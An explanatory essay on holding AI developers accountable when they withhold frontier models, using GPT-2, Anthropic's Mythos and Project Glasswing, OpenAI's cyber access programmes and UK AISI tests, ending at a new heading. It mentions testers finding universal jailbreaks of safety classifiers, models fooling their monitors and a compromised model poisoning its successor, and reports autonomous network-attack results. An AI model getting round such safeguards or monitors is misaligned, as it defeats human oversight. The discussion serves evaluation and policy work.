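# Public accountability when an AI developer limits access to its most capable model

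## What limiting access means and what accountability requires

An AI developer may keep its most capable model inside the company, share it with a few organisations it chooses, or widen access in stages over several months. A withheld model is one that its developer has built and uses but does not offer to the general public. Some developers withhold a model because they say it would help attackers too much, and some because they want time for testing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) also describes a commercial motive, which is that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

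Developers normally withhold a new model for some time before release. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies first, according to AI Frontiers, and in August 2025 OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in mathematics that it would not release for months. Withholding a model limits who can check the developer's statements about it. Anyone with an account can test a public model and publish what they find. When a model is withheld, the public has to rely on the developer's word, what people with access are free to say, and what the law can compel the developer to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI systems already get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

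### Who can run the model

Several arrangements lie between a secret model and a fully open one, and they differ in practice in who outside the company can run the model.

Under **internal use**, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The developer's staff use it for the company's own tasks, such as writing code, generating training data or testing other models, either before a release or without one. Most of the literature reserves the term for models that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work on the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. A narrow definition would stop covering a model once it goes on sale, although the model may continue the same sensitive work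 inside the company.

In a **limited release**, the developer lets selected outside organisations run the model on terms it sets. A recent example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026. The terms matter as much as which organisations get access, because they determine what partners may do with the model and what they may say about it afterwards.

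**General release with safeguards** lets anyone who signs up run the model, though it stays on the developer's servers. Safeguards are the filters, refusals and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The developer can tighten them or close an account at any time. Outsiders can only test the model and its safeguards together, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that the safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is. Query caps can also leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

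With **published weights**, the developer posts the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

Developers can move through these arrangements by staged release, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes as opening a model gradually over a set period and using the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Developers can lose control of the timetable. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

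### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the word accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, even if none follow. Without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is merely handing out information.

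When a company withholds a model, the actor is the company, which, unlike the model, can pay a fine. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) asks whether the AI itself can meet the same three parts and finds that too often nobody can question or sanction it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds that the forum needs standards to judge against. Unless someone has defined "acceptable", a regulator can say little in reply to a company that considers its risk acceptable.

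Now take the usual form of openness in the industry, a system card, which is the developer's published account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish a risk report, a written argument that the risk from their models is acceptable, with the evidence for it. Either document explains. Neither gives any particular reader the right to ask a follow-up question and get an answer, and neither attaches a penalty to a bad explanation. Publication therefore meets the first of the three requirements only, and when it is voluntary it meets even that one weakly, since Bovens wants an actor who feels obliged to come forward, as opposed to one who is free to give whatever account it likes. (He does accept self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. A company's public promise to publish can count, for as long as the company keeps it.)

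There are also reasons to doubt published documents. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out bad results. Much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so they propose audits by outsiders who can see the confidential material. Charnock and colleagues put more value on disclosure itself, because it leaves a record against which outsiders can later judge what the company does. Both positions seem right, because a record is worth having but someone must be able to use it.

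The main disagreement is over what counts as a consequence. Bovens includes anything from fines and vetoes to the loss of a public reputation, and he allows one body to ask the questions and another to punish. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that a record of decisions provides answerability, but that accountability begins only when the record can change something. At most AI laboratories today, it says, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

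Their argument is about timing, and its strength depends on which decision the company makes. Publishing weights is irreversible, so a later penalty can't repair the harm. Internal use can be nearly as hard to undo, because a faulty or compromised model that helps build its successor could poison the successor's training data, as Charnock and colleagues note. A company that wrongly withholds a model can still release it the next month, although people who went without it in the meantime will have lost out. After-the-fact accountability of the kind Bovens describes therefore works reasonably well for decisions to withhold.

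### Four claims and four ways to check them

A developer that withholds a model usually makes several claims at once, often in a single announcement:

1. The model can do certain things.
2. Releasing it would be dangerous.
3. The company's own use of it is safe.
4. The partners it has chosen will use the model in ways that serve the public.

A developer's claims about capability, the danger of release, the safety of internal use and its choice of partners need different evidence. The capability claim concerns only the model. The danger of release also depends on who would misuse the model, how good the defences are and how soon someone else will offer the same capabilities, so a model can be as capable as its developer says and still be safe to release. Whether internal use is safe depends mostly on the company. Charnock and colleagues list what an outsider would want to know: how long models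 work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool its own monitors. An outsider can't learn these things by querying the model. The claim about partners concerns the developer's choice and the contract, and judging it also requires knowing which organisations the developer left out.

**Running the model** is the most direct check on capability. How much a tester learns depends on the depth of access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal states and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. Deeper access helped when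 Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen requests. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", and Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Testers also need to know which version of a model they are testing, because two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) can differ in ability. Brundage and colleagues warn that even for a finished product, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

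**Accounts from people who have run the model** are the next best evidence, and their value depends on how freely those people can speak. Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that this gives developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, also raised the concern that outside testers would expect to lose their early access if they shared unflattering outputs. A favourable report is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a partner who hopes to keep access.

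**Examining the outputs** works when people can check an output without knowing how it was produced, such as a mathematical proof or a security flaw that the software's maker can confirm. This can be very strong evidence that the model, perhaps with human help, reached a result. It doesn't show how much help the model had or how many attempts failed, and it shows almost nothing about whether the company uses the model safely.

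**Reading documents the law requires** reveals the most about the company's own conduct. The developer has a legal duty to produce these documents, unlike those it publishes voluntarily, but it still writes them itself. Charnock and colleagues also find that neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what information about internal use a company should make public.

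None of these does much to support the claim about partners. The partners are best placed to say whether the choice was a good one, but they also benefit from it.

A few organisations did much of the checking in 2026. They work mostly on "frontier" models, which Brundage and colleagues define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold.
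- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary arrangements with the companies.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.
- METR is a non-profit in California that measures how much AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' evidence about risk.

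METR is a third-party evaluator, an organization outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about it. The two government institutes do the same kind of work.

### GPT-2: a withheld model in 2019

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited the risk that people would use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for instance in fake news, impersonation or phishing.

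In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for a discussion. It also promised to discuss the subject publicly again in six months, and did. In May it adopted the name "staged release" for what followed.

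| 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | Who else had the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | No partners announced |
| May | 355 million | Partners in AI and security research |
| August | 774 million | Four named research organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Everyone |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters.) OpenAI published the weights at each public stage, so it could not withdraw any of the releases. Its only precautions were to release smaller models first and to wait between stages. The full model went from internal use to limited release to published weights, without a stage in which the public used it on the company's servers, which is the most common arrangement now.

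One of the four claims, that the company's own use was safe, never came up with GPT-2. Nobody worried about what the model might do inside OpenAI, since it sometimes made basic errors, such as writing about fires burning under water.

The partners examined the claim of danger seriously, though only to a limited extent. Cornell University studied how readers reacted to the model's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism successfully trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect the model's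 text. By November, Cornell had credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the medium-sized model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full version. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full version.

These studies established that misuse was possible but could not determine how likely it was. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. This is weak evidence either way, because the version that had caused concern had not been publicly available during that time. The same lack of evidence would be expected if the model was harmless or if the delay had worked.

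OpenAI was fairly open about its choice of partners. It named the four organisations, said what each was studying, and published a version of the legal agreement for sharing the model. Outsiders usually see less than this today. The partners' findings informed the decision, but OpenAI still made it, and proposals to hand such choices to a neutral body came only later.

Critics called OpenAI's staged release a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected the reactions. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted a staged release for a similar model, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent. Peter Eckersley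 of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it in similar terms, saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

Outsiders could not test the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity, because it concerns motive. The company may have been worried and also enjoyed the attention. On the three parts of accountability, OpenAI explained itself at length although no law required it to, and anyone could put questions to it. It also testified to Congress in June on synthetic media. But nobody outside the company had a say over the release, and the only consequence it could expect was to its reputation.

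### Why outsiders could rebuild GPT-2

Outsiders could also check GPT-2 without OpenAI's permission by building the model themselves. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it.

One of the groups was essentially a single undergraduate, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich. He said in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 with free computing time from a Google research programme, and that he would publish the result on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He evidently did not release it then, since OpenAI wrote in August that no model of that size was public.

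That changed within days. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had rebuilt the full model, and the team put the weights online. They started from the code of Grover, an existing model of the same type, and adjusted it to match GPT-2's training objective. Following OpenAI's paper, they collected web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and others had voted up, kept only the English text, and removed near-duplicates. Google donated the cloud computing, which would have cost about $50,000. The copy scored about as well as the original on most of the standard tests of text prediction. The team had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers to clear up details, without success.

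So the capability claim held up on evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. The same evidence weakened the case for withholding the model, which relied on it being hard to copy. Cohen went further and told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models.

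Two students could not do this with a frontier model now. GPT-2's recipe was largely public, but Brundage and colleagues consider the way developers build today's leading systems largely opaque to outsiders. Training is also far more expensive. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost about 3.5-fold. AI Frontiers put frontier training runs at close to $1 billion in 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* gives a lower figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive run up to July 2026, with the cost of the hardware spread over its use. Even that is thousands of times what the Brown students needed. The builder would also need access to a data centre, and the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI cost $35 billion.

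Other large developers can still catch up quickly. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best model with published weights on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated the gap for offensive cyber tasks alone at four to seven months. If a developer claims that an ability is too dangerous to release, another company may therefore test that claim within the year by publishing a model that has it. But the comparison requires a score for the restricted model, and there is none if its developer has never let anyone measure it.

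## Claude Mythos Preview: how one company chose who got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The case for restricting access depended on these findings, but outsiders could check little of them at the time.

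Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the public learned of the selection.

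The partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if shared evenly, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body that includes companies and governments might be best placed to carry out such work.

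Anthropic published its report on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days, as an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). According to the update, the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave mostly totals and a few examples, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a fair reason, and the software industry has long waited about 90 days before publishing a new flaw. Anthropic also opened a public ledger of the flaws it was disclosing, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company did not update it until about the start of September.

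### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) named sectors (power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware) but no member organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO had received access, as had ENISA, which had lacked it since April.

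A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The two differ in their safeguards. When a Fable 5 user makes a risky request in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

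The timing is odd. On 2 June Anthropic had written that general release needed highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later it considered its safeguards good enough. Both statements can be true if the work was nearly finished, and an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company had put Fable 5 through internal evaluations and outside adversarial testing first. But the decision about when the model had become safe to sell was Anthropic's, as the decision to withhold it had been. (The US government intervened later in June, first suspending access to both models and then, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported, letting more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5.)

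In August Anthropic began to offer customers Claude Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack, and that the risk is much lower if a customer can only receive a suggested patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and began working with security companies to build the model into their products.

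Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for direct access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. An earlier version loosened the safeguards on weaker models for approved users. The new one includes the Mythos models and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
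|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

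Individuals verify their identity with a government ID. Penetration testing firms that want Red Team Access need evidence in their own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public register of known software flaws). A smaller firm without these can instead submit a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted sample of recent work. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews each of these applications "in collaboration with the US government". Existing Glasswing members move into this top tier.

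### The criteria and the gaps in them

Anthropic never published a single list of criteria for Glasswing. Its announcements between April and August contain these:

- In April, the organisation had to build or maintain critical software infrastructure. The launch partners' systems, Anthropic said, make up a very large part of what attackers can target.
- In June, a successful attack on the organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.
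- Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.
- The June group favoured industries that the first group had covered poorly, and vendors whose code many other organisations rely on.
- For later rounds, Anthropic gave priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the United States and overseas.
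- In August, it described further Glasswing members as protectors of critically important infrastructure with strict security controls.

Anthropic applied the figure of 100 million people only to "most" partners, so some fell below it and it was not a strict threshold. The company made the estimates itself and did not explain how. Counting people also favours suppliers with a global customer base. A power grid serving ten million people would fall far short, even though those people depend heavily on it. The June announcement didn't say what the security requirements were either. An applicant in October could read the rules and get a rough idea of whether it qualified, which had been impossible for the first six months.

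Anthropic has not published the full list of Project Glasswing members, the number of organisations that asked to join, or its reasons for turning any of them down. Some names are public because the members announced them. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) called BT the first British company to join publicly, so others may already have joined without announcing it. *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that a small number of Indian organisations had access but could not name them.

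There is a good reason to keep the organisations' names secret, since a hospital or a bank may not want attackers to know that it is fixing serious flaws. That reason does not apply to totals, such as how many organisations applied from each country and how many were given access.

Anthropic did not describe a way to appeal a rejection. Under the October rules, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

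### Partners with other ties to Anthropic

At least five of the eleven outside launch partners had financial ties to Anthropic, which chose them. Amazon and Google had invested in the company, and Anthropic (2025) listed Cisco's investment arm among the investors in its $3.5 billion funding round of March 2025. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* mentions new deals for computing capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Every participant was due to start paying for Mythos after the preview.

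Giving access to Amazon, Google and Microsoft doesn't prove favouritism. Any sensible list of organisations whose software the world depends on would include them, and Google competes directly with Anthropic in AI. Favouritism is a more serious concern with the organisations that received access but that Anthropic did not name, because outsiders cannot compare them with the ones it refused.

Security companies had the most to gain commercially. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were in the first group, while other vendors had to ask. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also pointed out that selective access lets a developer make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. The public cannot tell how much each motive influenced a given choice.

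### Confidentiality and pressure from Washington

For about the first five weeks, the partners could not speak freely. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic that its non-disclosure agreement stopped partners from warning other organisations about critical flaws. In the letter, included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he gave the example of a large hospital that finds a flaw and should be able to warn smaller hospitals running similar software.

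Anthropic disputed part of this. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that there had never been a specific Glasswing agreement of that kind. Partners had themselves asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets, and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. In mid-May it began telling them that they could generally disclose their membership. They could also share findings with other companies, regulators, the media or the public, as long as they followed the norms for disclosing flaws responsibly.

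Gottheimer credited his letter for the change in terms, while Anthropic said the programme had matured. Both may be right. The exchange met most of Bovens's criteria for accountability: an outsider publicly asked a pointed question, the company explained itself, and the terms changed. Gottheimer could not have ordered the change, though he sits in Congress, which can legislate.

The new terms didn't remove partners' other reason for caution, their wish to keep their access. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, an unnamed industry figure who had used the model through Glasswing called some of the public statements about it exaggerated. One anonymous remark is weak evidence about the model, but the anonymity is consistent with a worry about losing access.

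The White House pushed harder than Congress. In late April it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, The Decoder reported. The government also had a stake in the decision because the National Security Agency was already using the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was talking with the government about adding more organisations. Five weeks later it added about 150, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed, after what it described as close collaboration with the US government and others. The public has not learned what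 changed the government's mind, or whether the government removed any organisations from the list.

### Should the developer choose?

In April there was a strong case for letting Anthropic decide who got access. It knew better than anyone else what the model could do, and it could act at once. Other developers would soon have similar models (in June, Anthropic estimated six to twelve months), so setting up a committee would have left less time for repairs. Security practice also favours telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

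More users also mean more chances of misuse. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, when only about 50 organisations were supposed to have it.

Crespo, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the company's restraint to practice in aviation and nuclear power, where safety has to be shown before anything operates at scale. The comparison supports holding the model back, but it gives less support to letting the developer judge the model's safety, since aircraft makers don't certify their own aircraft. Crespo himself wants independent validation to be mandatory.

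The best-known objection came ten days after the announcement, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie. They wrote that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly and that it made sense to start with the largest vendors, but they objected to a private company deciding alone which critical infrastructure gets defended first. The company's staff, budget and expertise are finite, so it will miss things, and when it does, the people who depend on a hospital or a power grid will be harmed by a choice they had no say in.

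They also argued that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which covers browsers, the Linux kernel and other widely used software most heavily. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems appear less in that data, so the model is less likely to find their flaws unaided. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the missing expertise. Defenders therefore need specialists too, and fifty companies, however well chosen, can't replace a whole research community.

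Schneier and Lie asked for internationally coordinated auditing, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They said the model itself did not need to become widely available.

Another objection is that no private company has the standing to rank states and their infrastructure, however good its intentions. This objection would apply even if Anthropic's choices were technically perfect. A developer that favours organisations that protect democracy has to decide which states are democratic enough, what to do about an ally that is becoming less so, and whom to help when two sides claim to be the government. A powerful state that is refused access may also threaten a smaller one that has it. A narrower rule, such as giving access to "credible defenders", sounds technical but still requires political judgements. An American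 company may see the firms that run services Americans use as the credible defenders, while citizens of a middle-sized country might put their own government's cybersecurity agency first.

Anthropic's argument about speed is convincing for April but gets weaker with every month. An emergency can excuse a hurried first list, but it can't explain why detailed rules took until October, after a large expansion and a public release.

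Anthropic understood its model, but it had no special knowledge of water systems or hospital equipment, and its decisions about access covered those too. The June expansion into power, water and healthcare addressed part of Schneier and Lie's complaint and suggests that the first list had the gaps they described.

The developer's case is stronger on misuse. Funded access for academics would add many users, some with weaker security than a large bank, and Schneier and Lie do not say how to manage that. The August products ease the problem for defenders who only need a patch, but they do not help researchers who want to probe the model. The risk of misuse is not a good reason to reject the other two proposals, though, because an auditor adds few users and a published error rate adds none. Anthropic published some figures of this kind in May, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026),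 Schneier objected that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

The legitimacy argument is hard to refute, but it offered little guidance in April. No neutral body existed to take over the decision. Keeping the model inside Anthropic would have left everyone undefended, and releasing it to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Either way, one company would still have been making a choice about other people's safety. Letting the US government decide who got access would have involved elected officials, but only Americans elect them, so an organisation in India or Belgium could still raise the same objection. That objection also applies to the top tier of the October programme, where a foreign power company's application goes through a review that involves the US government.

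The April decision seems defensible as a stopgap. The failure to publish reasons or offer any outside review of refusals is much harder to defend, because neither step would have required a new institution or expanded access to the model.

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI took a different approach, at least in principle. It had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and on 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it would expand this to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, which it hoped to automate over time. It added, in an apparent criticism of Anthropic, that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

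Anyone could therefore start an application, whereas Glasswing had begun with partners that Anthropic picked. This difference matters most for small organisations. An independent researcher with no contacts at the company can submit a passport photograph, but is unlikely to be on a list of firms whose failure would affect 100 million people.

The difference was smaller for the most sensitive tools. On the same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. It first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that applicants who passed the identity check still had to fill in a separate form to get the best tools. He saw little difference from Anthropic's approach.

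In May OpenAI set out three levels of access to its next model. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got it with looser safeguards, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

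The two companies' decisions were less alike than they look. A person whom OpenAI turned down could still use GPT-5.5 for most things and test much of what the company said about it, whereas before June a person outside Glasswing could not use a Mythos model at all. OpenAI could be more open because it was mostly restricting certain uses of a model that the public already had.

After Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was in a similar position. Its October programme resembles OpenAI's in most respects, with applications, identity checks and tiers. OpenAI's April and May announcements do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company either.

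## Checking the claims about Mythos from outside

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it said the model could do. It said the model was far ahead of its predecessors at both discovery, which means finding a programming mistake that an attacker could use, and exploitation, which means building an attack that uses the mistake. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates these two claims.

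*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by Anthropic staff, describes a test in which two models tried to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so these attacks would not have worked unchanged on an ordinary user's computer. Anyone who wanted to check such claims needed either access to the model or evidence that did not depend on it.

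### The British government's tests

AISI ran its own tests on Mythos Preview before launch. In capture-the-flag exercises, the tester hides a piece of text inside a vulnerable system and the model has to break in to read it. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time.

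Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

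AISI said its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

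In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

AISI's April results described a weaker model than the one Glasswing partners were using, and the public did not learn this until May. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version from the "April" version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants on launch day. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reported that partners had the checkpoint from AISI's second test. AISI designed and ran its own tests, which makes its results unusually independent, but it could only test the version that Anthropic supplied.

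The confusion over versions affected the argument about whether to withhold the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. *How good is Mythos?*, from the newsletter Point Estimate, found the two models almost exactly tied on the average number of steps. If a public model was just as capable, withholding Mythos achieved little. Epoch AI replied in June that such comparisons were fair to the early version but not to the April one. Its index, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, put the April version about seven months ahead of the recent trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the size of the lead is much less certain than its existence.

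AISI's shorter tests also became too easy. AISI estimated that each of the six longest tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every run, even with a tight limit on tokens. When a model passes every test, testers learn only that its ability exceeds what the hardest task requires. AISI said it was building harder simulations with active defences.

### What users found in their own code

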